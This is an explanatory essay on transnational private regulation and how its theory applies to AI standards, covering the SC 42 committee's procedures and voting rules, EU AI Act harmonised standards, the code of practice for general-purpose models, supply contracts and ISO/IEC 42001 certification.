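# Transnational private regulation as a model for industry-led AI standards and codes

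## What transnational private regulation is

In transnational private regulation, private bodies make rules for conduct that apply across borders. Firms, trade associations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and groups of experts make these rules, and often also check whether firms follow them and penalise those that don't. Such rules cover accounting, food safety, advertising, derivatives trading and forest management. They now also cover artificial intelligence (AI), for which expert committees write international standards and leading companies sign codes of conduct. Fabrizio Cafaggi, an Italian scholar of private law, developed one influential legal theory of transnational private regulation. His main papers on it date from 2010 and 2011 and do not discuss AI.

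### Two schemes for forests

Governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, and later attempts also failed. In 1993 a group led by environmental NGOs founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets rules for forest management and lets forest owners who meet them label their timber. The rules require owners to conserve biological diversity, water and soils, obey environmental law, and protect workers and local communities. Soon afterwards the trade association of American wood and paper companies set up a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Its rules partly resembled the Council's but suited industrial forestry better.

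*The Architecture of Transnational Private Regulation* (Cafaggi 2012, first issued in 2011) describes a common sequence in which NGOs that are not represented in an industry's own rule-making create their own body, and businesses respond by creating another. Fair trade followed a similar course.

Both forestry schemes use a small set of instruments that recur in every other field. A standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, process or organisation, precise enough to be checked. A code is a set of commitments about conduct that firms agree to follow, and is usually looser than a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition by another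 independent body that the certifier is competent to certify.

In forestry, the Council lays down ten principles, national and regional standards turn these into criteria, and an accredited certifier inspects the forest against them. Not every scheme includes all these steps. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and according to its *How to become a certification body*, a certifier may decide for itself whether to seek accreditation. A certificate can therefore come from a firm whose competence no outsider has examined.

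### Why private bodies took up the work

Cafaggi (2010), in *New Foundations of Transnational Private Regulation*, defines transnational private regulation as "a new body of rules, practices and processes, created primarily by private actors". These actors may use their own power or power delegated to them by international law or a national statute. Cafaggi attributes the growth of such rules to two simultaneous shifts in regulatory power, from the national level to the global and from public bodies to private ones. For example, a food-quality code that an association of retailers writes for its suppliers abroad reflects both shifts.

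Cafaggi (2014), in *Los nuevos fundamentos de la regulación privada transnacional*, the Spanish translation of the paper's 2011 journal version, gives seven reasons for the move to transnational private regulation. Several are failures of states. National rules differ, which hampers trade, and treaties meant to harmonise them are hard to conclude and unevenly applied. States are also poor at inspecting what happens outside their borders. In the food scares of the 1990s, importing countries could not control hazards that arose in exporting countries, so they shifted responsibility onto the companies in the supply chain. International law helped little because it holds states responsible and seldom applies to firms directly. According to *Transnational private regulation and human rights*, international organisations mostly lack the authority to make binding rules, and what they issue instead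 comes close to the lowest common denominator.

The remaining reasons have less to do with state failure. The internet gave private actors regulatory power. Long-established technical standards bodies moved from specifying products to specifying how firms should run their processes. Private rules also create winners and losers, which prompts the losers to seek different rules. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance, while small suppliers, many of them in developing countries, may lose access to the market.

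*Transnational Private Regulation*, a literature survey by Verbruggen and Paiement (2017), contrasts this explanation with Tim Bartley's work on labour and environmental certification. Bartley argues that market needs and state failure cannot account for the rise of certification in particular, and that political conflict over how to regulate global business, and the compromises it produced, explain it better. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli also put politics first in their 2011 book on international standard-setting.

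The forestry case partly supports Bartley's account. Government failure explains why others wrote rules for forests, but the dispute between NGOs and timber companies explains why there are two sets of rules. Still, the two accounts are closer than they seem, because Cafaggi's 2011 paper also treats conflicts of interest among private actors as a main cause of the growth in standards and in the bodies that write them.

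### Regulators, regulatees and beneficiaries

Merchants have made rules for one another since the Middle Ages. These rules, which lawyers call merchant law or *lex mercatoria*, are arguably the oldest form of transnational private regulation. Cafaggi distinguishes modern regimes from merchant law because they aim more openly at regulating behaviour, NGOs help to run them, and they affect people who are not traders.

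The contrast with ordinary self-regulation, in which firms make the rules they have to follow, matters more for the theory. Cafaggi instead describes a relationship between a regulator, its regulatees and its beneficiaries. Regulatees are the firms that a private rule is meant to bind. Beneficiaries are the people who gain when regulatees comply and suffer when they do not, whether or not they belong to the body that makes the rule. Some beneficiaries are intended, such as the investors and depositors whom financial rules are meant to protect. Others are incidental, such as the taxpayers who had no place in the design of private financial rules before 2008 but bore part of the cost when those rules failed.

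A club can judge its rules by whether members follow them, but a body that claims to protect outsiders could have perfect compliance and still fail if its rules were too weak. Cafaggi therefore measures effectiveness by what happens to these outsiders, the beneficiaries, as well as by what the regulatees do.

The test of legitimacy, meaning a rule-maker's acceptance as rightful, changes with it. Cafaggi uses two terms from political science here without defining them. Input legitimacy is the acceptance a rule earns through who takes part in making it, and output legitimacy is the acceptance it earns by working well. Private regulators start at a disadvantage on input legitimacy because, as Verbruggen and Paiement point out, they have no representative democratic structures, often no mandate from a state, and little exposure to parliamentary committees, ombudsmen or judicial review. Cafaggi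 still rejects as deeply unsatisfactory the division in which private rules offer effectiveness and public rules offer legitimacy.

Advertising is an example of how a private body can repair the deficit. National self-regulatory organisations set up panels to deal with unfair competition between advertisers. Consumer groups began to bring complaints to these panels, first about misleading advertisements and later about violations of fundamental rights, and the system shifted towards protecting the public. Some of the organisations then gave consumer groups a place in their governance and on their enforcement bodies. According to Cafaggi, public institutions often support such changes indirectly, by giving the private regulator legitimacy in exchange for wider participation.

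Beneficiaries can also influence firms through their spending. Cafaggi argues that firms will sign up to a voluntary regime only if the beneficiaries recognise and value it. This seems right for shoppers who choose timber by its label, but it is much less convincing where the beneficiaries buy nothing from the firm. Cafaggi himself finds that retailers in supply chains have good reason to police food safety on behalf of their customers, but weak reasons or none to police working conditions on behalf of a supplier's employees.

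### The forms a regime can take

Regimes differ in how much choice they leave to firms. In a voluntary regime, firms decide whether to join. In a promoted regime, firms can still refuse, but those that join receive a tax advantage or some other benefit. In a mandatory regime, legislation or an administrative rule obliges firms to comply with the private rules. Cafaggi concentrates on voluntary regimes, but he recognizes that states still influence them. Governments often push private regulators to account for beneficiaries' interests by threatening to legislate. They almost never threaten a new treaty, and more often threaten regional law, such as European law, that might spread to other countries.

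They also differ in legal form. Some are based on contracts in which firms exchange promises about their conduct, either in many similar two-party agreements along a supply chain or in one agreement with many parties. Others are based on an organisation, typically an association such as the Council or ISO, or a foundation such as the one behind international accounting standards. Most combine the two. In derivatives trading, for example, an association of banks and law firms drafts the master agreement that traders sign with each other.

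Within an organisation, the position of the beneficiaries matters most. They may be outside it, as with the International Chamber of Commerce, where business writes rules for business and outsiders have at most a right to comment or seek review. They may control it, in which case an NGO or a coalition of NGOs writes the rules, and firms accept them by contract under pressure from the market and campaigners. Or they may share control with the firms being regulated, as they now do in the Forest Stewardship Council. It has separate chambers for social and indigenous organisations, environmental organisations and economic interests, and industry holds one third of the votes.

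Expert bodies fit this scheme less neatly. Their authority comes from technical knowledge and supposed independence from both sides, and ISO is the usual example. Cafaggi suspects that handing a question to experts can be a way of disguising a conflict as a scientific question. He adds that the interests of regulatees used to drive technical standardisation and to some extent still do, although ISO has tried, with only partial success, to involve others.

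Conflicts between regulatees and beneficiaries can occur at different levels, nearly all of which can be seen in forestry. They can occur within a single body, as when the Council's economic and environmental chambers disagree. They can occur within a regime, Cafaggi's word for a policy field with one or more regulators, as when the Council competes with the Initiative. They can also occur between regimes with different aims, as when an environmental rule that restricts imports conflicts with rules on free trade.

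Cafaggi uses "micro-governance" for the handling of disputes inside or around one organisation. Its tools are membership, board seats, voting rules and internal complaints procedures, and courts seldom intervene. Macro-governance deals with conflicts between organisations or regimes. No general rule settles which private norm prevails, so a company that complies with trade rules may still face sanctions under a code of conduct on social responsibility. Because the parties also cannot outvote one another, they have to negotiate. ISO, for instance, has signed memoranda with the International Labour Organization and other bodies that make its standard-setting subject to their backing. When negotiation fails or excludes the people who bear the burden, the dispute tends to end up in court, usually a national one.

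The number of regulators in a field also affects how they are held to account. If there is only one, dissatisfied members have to argue from within, but if there are several, they can leave fairly easily. Cafaggi expects competition to play a larger part in accountability when there are several. But competition may not help the people the rules are meant to protect. A timber company that finds the Council too strict can switch to the Initiative, but the people protected by the Council's rules cannot. Cafaggi also observes that having many standards adds to uncertainty without necessarily producing better regulation, and that older regimes tend to consolidate.

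### Free to join, bound once in

Cafaggi considers private regulation voluntary only in the sense that firms can choose whether to join. "Once they are in, they are legally bound", he writes, and a breach exposes them to legal sanctions. The obligation arises under private law, when a firm accepts an association's rules as a member or signs a contract to join an NGO's scheme. The regulator can warn, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and can also use any remedies the contract provides. Cafaggi therefore objects to classing private regulation as soft law, which refers to non-binding norms issued by states and international organisations.

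The claim holds only for regimes that have such a contract or membership. A company that buys a copy of a standard and applies it in-house has promised nothing to anyone and can stop at any time. A public pledge with no counterparty is much the same, at least under contract law. Even where a real obligation exists, its force varies between jurisdictions, because private regimes share no common body of transnational law and national private law fills the gaps. Cafaggi accepts that this produces inconsistencies within a single regime.

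Firms can also lose some of their freedom to stay out. If a firm needs a certificate to enter a market or compete in it, its freedom to refuse is mostly formal. Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, found that forestry certification was nominally voluntary but increasingly mandatory in practice. Courts can narrow the choice further by treating a private standard as part of customary law. Outright delegation, in which an international organisation empowers a private body to make mandatory rules, is rarer.

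Cafaggi does not offer a checklist, but his distinctions yield four questions to put to any private regime, in forestry or elsewhere:

1. Who writes the rules, and how are the votes divided between regulatees, beneficiaries and experts?
2. Whom do the rules protect, and can those people take part, complain or sue?
3. What makes firms join: customers, a public benefit, the threat of legislation, or the lack of any other way into the market?
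4. What follows a breach, who decides that there has been one, and can the firm avoid the consequences by leaving?

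## Who writes international standards, and whose interests prevail

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli studied particular rule-making bodies and came to share Cafaggi's suspicion of expert rule-making. They found that the technical experts who write rules for world markets are engaged in politics, with winners and losers, even though they argue in technical language.

Their cases are three private bodies. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes financial reporting rules that companies use in more than a hundred countries. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, account for 85 percent of international product standards. None of the three is a certification scheme like the Forest Stewardship Council, so the findings may not apply to such schemes.

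### One rule-maker or several

Büthe and Mattli classify global rule-making by whether public or private bodies make the rules and whether one set of rules prevails through market competition or through an institution. Governments that negotiate a treaty make public rules without market competition. Governments can also compete, each regulating its own territory, until companies everywhere follow one country's rules because that is easier than following several. In private competition, firms, consortia or NGOs each try to make their own standard the one that everyone uses. The rival forestry schemes fit this description, although the book is not about them.

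The book is about the remaining combination, private rule-making without a market. One organisation, called a focal institution, is recognised as the place to make rules in its field, and conflicts of interest occur inside it. The standards it adopts become the global rules because no other organisation seriously competes to set them.

Governments do much to put a body in this position. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* explains that regulators often lacked the expertise and resources needed for complex rules in integrated markets. Governments therefore wrote a preference for private international standards into the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, G7 and G20 agreements, and many national laws. For example, the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards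 where these exist, though with broad exceptions.

### Early information and a single voice

Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence in a focal institution depends on how well its own standards organisations fit the international body's procedures, rather than on the size of its economy. They call this fit institutional complementarity. Where the fit is good, domestic organisations tell firms early what is coming onto the international agenda and combine the firms' views into a single national position.

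ISO and IEC procedures make it fairly clear why early involvement and agreement among a country's firms would matter. A project begins with a proposal that includes a draft or an outline, and experts from the countries that volunteer then write the text. A firm that first hears of the project at the formal vote sees a nearly finished document. Its country can vote yes, no or abstain, but it cannot make a yes conditional on changes. Each country has one vote, so disagreement among its firms may leave it with a weak position or none.

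US interests tend to prevail in international accounting rules and European interests in international product standards. Economic power alone does not explain this difference, but the way each side organises standard-setting does. American accounting has one dominant standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, whereas hundreds of private organisations write American product standards. European countries typically have one national organisation each for product standards, and these cooperate through regional bodies. Europe had no comparable structure in accounting.

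Private bodies need to keep few records, so the evidence comes largely from the people involved. According to The Regulatory Review, the project surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and industries and conducted over 200 interviews. That is a lot of evidence for a field with so little public data, but it mostly shows what people at firms know and remember, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of successive drafts of a standard would be.

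The main criticism concerns people outside the industry. The book is optimistic that modest public funding could sustain public participation in technical rule-making. *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the book, cites later research suggesting that this is much harder in complex, fast-changing fields, even with some funding. If the later research is right, a country can have excellent standards institutions and send a well-informed, unified position to Geneva that reflects only its industry's interests. Complementarity explains which country's participants prevail, but it does not ensure that beneficiaries are among those participants.

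### SC 42, the committee for AI

International AI standards come mainly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and the IEC. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018.

The members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 are national standards organisations, one for each country. Participating members (P-members) must vote on drafts, while observing members (O-members) follow the work. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members and six published standards. By September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 publications and 61 active projects. More than 800 experts take part, and a third of the member countries are developing.

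Much of the output is groundwork. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and auditors can certify organisations against it.

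The leadership posts give a rough idea of who organises the work. Of the 19 posts in the 2025 plan, European national bodies hold nine (four of them Irish), the United States holds four, including the chair and the committee manager, and Japan holds three. China, South Africa and Australia hold one each. Officers should set national positions aside, so this is weak evidence of whose interests prevail, but it shows that developing countries have a much smaller share of the leadership than of the membership.

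Outside organisations can take part in SC 42 as liaisons, and ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the European Commission and the Partnership on AI among them. These liaisons can nominate experts to the groups that draft standards, but only national bodies vote. In Cafaggi's terms, some representatives of the beneficiaries have a voice in SC 42 but no share of the control, whereas such representatives do share control of the Forest Stewardship Council.

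### From proposal to standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their joint Directives:

1. **Proposal.** P-members vote for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five must commit experts.
2. **Preparation.** The experts write a working draft.
3. **Committee.** National bodies comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks, and the experts revise it until the chair finds consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
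4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote for 12 weeks.
5. **Approval.** If the text needs technical changes after the enquiry, a final draft normally goes to a further six-week vote. Otherwise it goes straight to publication.

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting time spent drafting and revising. Using every permitted shortcut reduces these periods to 20 weeks.

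Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, and does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is "sustained", so the outcome depends heavily on the chair's judgement. The leaders must try to resolve such opposition, but under the Directives it "is not akin to a right to veto". Objectors can appeal.

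The formal votes depend less on judgement. At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The count excludes abstentions and, at the enquiry stage, negative votes submitted without technical comments.

Suppose that 45 P-members vote and nobody else does. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so 12 noes defeat it even if the other 33 countries support it. If 15 of the 45 abstain, only 30 votes count, and eight noes are enough. The 15 countries may have meant to stay neutral, but their abstentions make it easier for others to stop the standard.

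The requirement for technical comments can also change the outcome. If one of the 12 objectors votes no at the enquiry stage without technical comments, that vote is not counted. This leaves 11 noes among 44 votes, which is exactly a quarter, so the draft passes.

In these examples the two-thirds test never changes the result, because a draft with at most a quarter of votes against it has at least three quarters in favour. It can change the result when countries outside the committee vote, as ISO allows all its full members to do. If 20 of them vote yes and all 45 P-members vote, the quarter rule alone would allow 16 votes against. But if all 16 come from P-members, only 29 of the 45 are in favour, just short of two thirds, so the draft fails. The outside support has still raised the number of P-members needed to block the draft from 12 to 16.

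### Who takes part

Equal votes do not produce equal influence. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people with experience of AI standards, including standards writers, members of competing bodies, and users in government and business. They asked in particular about standards for fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Several interviewees praised the range of countries in SC 42, and one said AI standardisation was the most diverse standards process they had joined.

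Civil society organisations, smaller companies and participants from the Global South were underrepresented. Taking part takes time and money, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Meeting attendance also suggests that participation is uneven. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) put expected attendance at SC 42's April 2026 plenary at more than 35 national bodies, roughly half of the committee's membership.

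Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that Global South members often abstained because they had taken little part in the discussion. Under the voting rules, each abstention reduces the total number of votes counted and so gives more weight to the votes of better-resourced countries, including their votes to block.

Some interviewees also said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. A multinational can then help shape the positions of many countries, each of which has a vote. Influence still runs through national institutions, as the 2011 theory holds, but apparent agreement among several countries may partly reflect one company's view.

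Other AI companies hardly take part. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI developers as largely absent, and said that these firms had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) had already found leading AI research organisations "conspicuously absent" from standards work and urged them to build the capacity to join. Büthe and Mattli's framework is about firms that lose because they learn of standards work too late or present divided positions, so it is less useful for explaining why firms that could have influence stay away.

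### The speed objection

According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. SC 42 has taken somewhat longer. The intervals below, for four recent documents, run from the meeting at which the committee agreed to put the proposal to a vote, as summarised by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), to the publication date in the 2025 business plan.

| Document | Decision to hold the proposal vote | Publication | Months |
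|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability (TS 6254) | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 |
| Unwanted bias (TS 12791) | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 |
| Impact assessment (42005) | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
| Requirements for AI certifiers (42006) | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |

The document on bias illustrates the problem. SC 42 agreed to the vote a year before ChatGPT was released. The finished text covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, such as those that rank job applicants. Roberts and Ziosi point out that it does not focus on language models, which produce text and serve many purposes, so it is unclear how far its methods apply to them.

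Even vocabulary takes years to standardize. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the timetable for an amendment to its AI terminology standard to 36 months, with publication due in October 2026. In the 2025 business plan, the group for computational methods put a "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

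These bodies are slow partly because of the procedures that give them their standing. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had delayed the work further, because newcomers reopened points on which the group had nearly agreed. ISO and the IEC have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. These are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted.

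Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend "trailing-edge" work for ISO and the IEC, meaning that these bodies should standardise settled practice rather than frontier practice. They should concentrate on management and process rules that will still apply when the technology changes. Faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, should write the detailed specifications, including tests for new models. For instance, a standard might require a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, and a consortium's specification would describe the test.

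This seems right about the timetable. But the detailed test may matter more than the general duty to test, and the proposal leaves much of that detail to bodies closer to the companies. An industry consortium has no national votes and doesn't have to include consumer groups. Roberts and Ziosi worry about corporate capture in ISO's fast procedures, and this worry applies at least as much to consortia. A government institute avoids some of this, but it answers to one government.

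Their evidence also has limits, and they do not present their case as representative of all AI standards. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise because countries disagree about what it requires. One interviewee noted that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for hiring discrimination would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Countries might agree sooner on a test for something such as software vulnerabilities.

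### How far the 2011 theory fits AI

The theory fits quite well inside SC 42. The committee uses the procedures that Büthe and Mattli studied, so a country still gains by learning of projects early and arriving with one position. China appears to be organising for this. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reported that more than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended three days of meetings of China's national AI standards committee in December 2025.

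Singapore has proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, and the country's media and technology regulator organised the April 2026 meeting that was to discuss it. Büthe and Mattli found that states played little part in the standard-setting they studied, but in AI some states are working quite openly through the private process.

AI fits the idea of a focal institution less well. SC 42 is the focal point for AI within ISO and the IEC, but not for AI standards as a whole. The engineers' association IEEE writes its own AI standards, and European standards organisations are preparing others to support the EU's AI Act. The consortium MLCommons publishes safety benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, issues technical reports. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that the number of options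 was overwhelming. AI looks more like forestry than accounting in this respect, because companies can pick the forum that suits them.

Large companies may not need a forum to set standards. Büthe and colleagues summarise an argument by Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman that the dominant digital platforms are so central to AI that their own practices become de facto standards, without bargaining with others. On this account, a platform company can set a rule for the industry by changing its product.

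AI technology does not push firms towards a common standard. Railways need a shared gauge so that trains can run from one network to the next, but a chatbot works even if its rivals follow different safety rules. Most AI standards instead address externalities, meaning harms to people other than the developer. Roberts and Ziosi use this difference to explain why ISO should not simply give way to newer bodies, as it did over the internet. Internet companies needed shared protocols for their products to work, so they had good reason to support whichever body could deliver them. An AI developer has no such need, and is unlikely to adopt a demanding safety standard unless customers, regulators or concern for its reputation give it a reason to.

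## How voluntary standards come to bind firms

A voluntary standard can become hard for firms to refuse. Governments can give a legal advantage to firms that follow it, buyers can require it in their contracts, and auditors can certify firms that meet it, giving them a credential that customers ask to see.

### World trade rules

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade binds governments, not firms. Article 2.4 lets a country's mandatory product rules depart from a relevant international standard only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the country's purpose. Under Article 2.5, if a rule serves a recognised aim such as safety and follows the standard, other members must presume that it does not obstruct trade unnecessarily, though they can try to prove otherwise.

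Peru used Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to challenge a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species. Peruvian exporters sold a Pacific species, which an international food standard allowed them to call sardines if they added its origin. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002, and Europe changed its rule.

AI standards could work the same way, but probably less strongly. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is arguably a service. WTO law has a much weaker rule on standards for services. Enforcement has also weakened since the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. After that, a government that lost a case could stall it by appealing, because the Appellate Body could not hear the appeal.

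### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to manage risks, keep records and meet requirements on accuracy and security. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to private standards bodies. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry.

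The Commission first requests a standard. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes the text. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to devise and defend its own way of complying with the law. In Cafaggi's terms, this is a promoted regime.

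According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one AI standard had this status as of the paper's last update on 21 October 2026. That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists as part of the same programme, were still to come.

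The programme is well behind schedule. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced exceptional measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

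The EU relied on private standards bodies for the detail of the AI Act, so the law's timetable came to depend on them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the greater-than-expected burden of compliance to delayed standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It postpones the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if standards bodies fail to deliver, but the EU preferred to wait.

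SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, had been available since December 2023. But the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a firm no presumption of conformity. This weakens SC 42's position as a focal institution, because the largest legal benefit of following an AI standard goes to firms that use a European one.

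### A code that is voluntary to sign

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a code of practice but no harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office drafted the code, with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

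The same legal duties and penalties apply to providers whether or not they sign the code. Under the AI Act, a signatory may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while a provider that has not signed must show other adequate means of compliance. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

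The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, infers that the office expects them to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a company that refuses to sign is still held to most of the code's content, because the office assesses it against the same chapters.

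Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, as European Parliament Research points out. The Commission nevertheless presents the code as a comparable compliance tool. The code is only partly private, since a public authority organised its drafting and enforces the law behind it. A separate voluntary code on transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

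### Supply contracts

A large buyer can make a standard binding on a supplier by referring to it in their contract, even if no law requires the standard. Cafaggi's *The Regulatory Functions of Transnational Commercial Contracts* (2013) describes this practice and cites a 2008 agreement in which Motorola required Forward Industries to run an environmental management system that met ISO 14001 or an equivalent standard. Forward also had to pay at least the legal minimum wage and could not routinely make people work more than six days in a row. The contract allowed Motorola to enforce the environmental requirement, which ISO had no power to do.

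When a supply contract incorporates a code, one violation can have several consequences. In Cafaggi's example, a farmer exceeds the pesticide limit in a food-safety code. The buyer can demand replacement goods, damages or a lower price, and the body that runs the code can warn, fine or exclude the farmer. If the buyer also required certification, the farmer may have broken the agreement with the certifier as well. The commercial remedies compensate the buyer, while the regulatory ones are meant to restore compliance and deter further violations.

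The people the clause protects may still be unable to enforce it. Workers at foreign suppliers of Wal-Mart sued the company in the United States over labour standards in its supply contracts. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected their claim, holding that Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect suppliers but had not promised to do so.

Cafaggi does not discuss AI, and the mechanism does not transfer easily to the leading developers because it depends on a buyer that the supplier cannot do without. A supermarket chain may take most of a grower's crop, whereas a handful of frontier AI developers sell the same models to a great many customers. These developers regulate their customers, most of whom accept standard terms, through usage policies that restrict what they may do with a model.

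Governments, large banks and the cloud companies that resell models have more bargaining power. But the biggest cloud companies also build models or own stakes in developers, so it is doubtful that they would enforce standards. A bank mainly wants a model that is reliable and keeps its data private, and has much less reason to use its bargaining power to reduce risks to other people. Similarly, the retailers in Cafaggi's earlier work policed food safety more readily than suppliers' working conditions. Contracts look more promising further down the supply chain, where a hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool from a small vendor that lacks a certificate.

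### From accreditor to certificate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification from Schellman Compliance, an American audit firm. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a private body, had accredited Schellman for this work. General rules require certifiers of management systems to be competent and impartial, and ISO/IEC 42006 now adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems.

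A certification audit against ISO/IEC 42001 has two stages. The auditors first read the firm's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessment and list of controls. The standard contains 38 reference controls on matters such as data quality, impact assessment and how staff can report concerns. A firm can leave some out if it justifies doing so. In the second stage, the auditors interview staff and sample records to check whether the firm does what its documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year.

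A firm with a minor failing must produce a plan to correct it. A major failing blocks the certificate until the certifier has verified the correction, and if that takes more than six months, the firm must repeat the second stage. A firm that fails seriously or persistently after certification faces suspension, usually for no more than six months, and then withdrawal. The firm pays no fine and can keep selling its models, so these sanctions harm it only if customers or regulators care about the certificate.

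The auditor examines how a firm manages AI but does not test the AI itself. The standard requires a developer to have a process for identifying and treating risks, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not list dangerous abilities to test for. The firm decides how much risk is acceptable and which of its activities the certificate covers, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one would release a model that the other would hold back. However, a certified firm is more likely to have assigned responsibility for AI risks and kept records, which would help anyone who later investigates an accident.

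### Two tests of private auditing

The evidence on whether certificates change what firms do is better in environmental regulation than in AI. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied ISO 14001, a management standard built much like ISO/IEC 42001. They call it a programme with a "weak sword" because it requires outside audits but doesn't require firms to publish the results, and ISO punishes no one. Among more than 3,000 facilities that US regulators classed as major sources of air pollution, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

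Firms that already meant to clean up may have been the ones that sought certification. Potoski and Prakash tried to account for this by controlling for each facility's past emissions and legal violations, and by modelling the decision to join alongside its effect. These methods help but can't fully replace random assignment. Every facility in the study was also subject to the Clean Air Act, so the result shows what a weak private programme added to a strong public one, but it is little evidence of how such a programme would perform alone.

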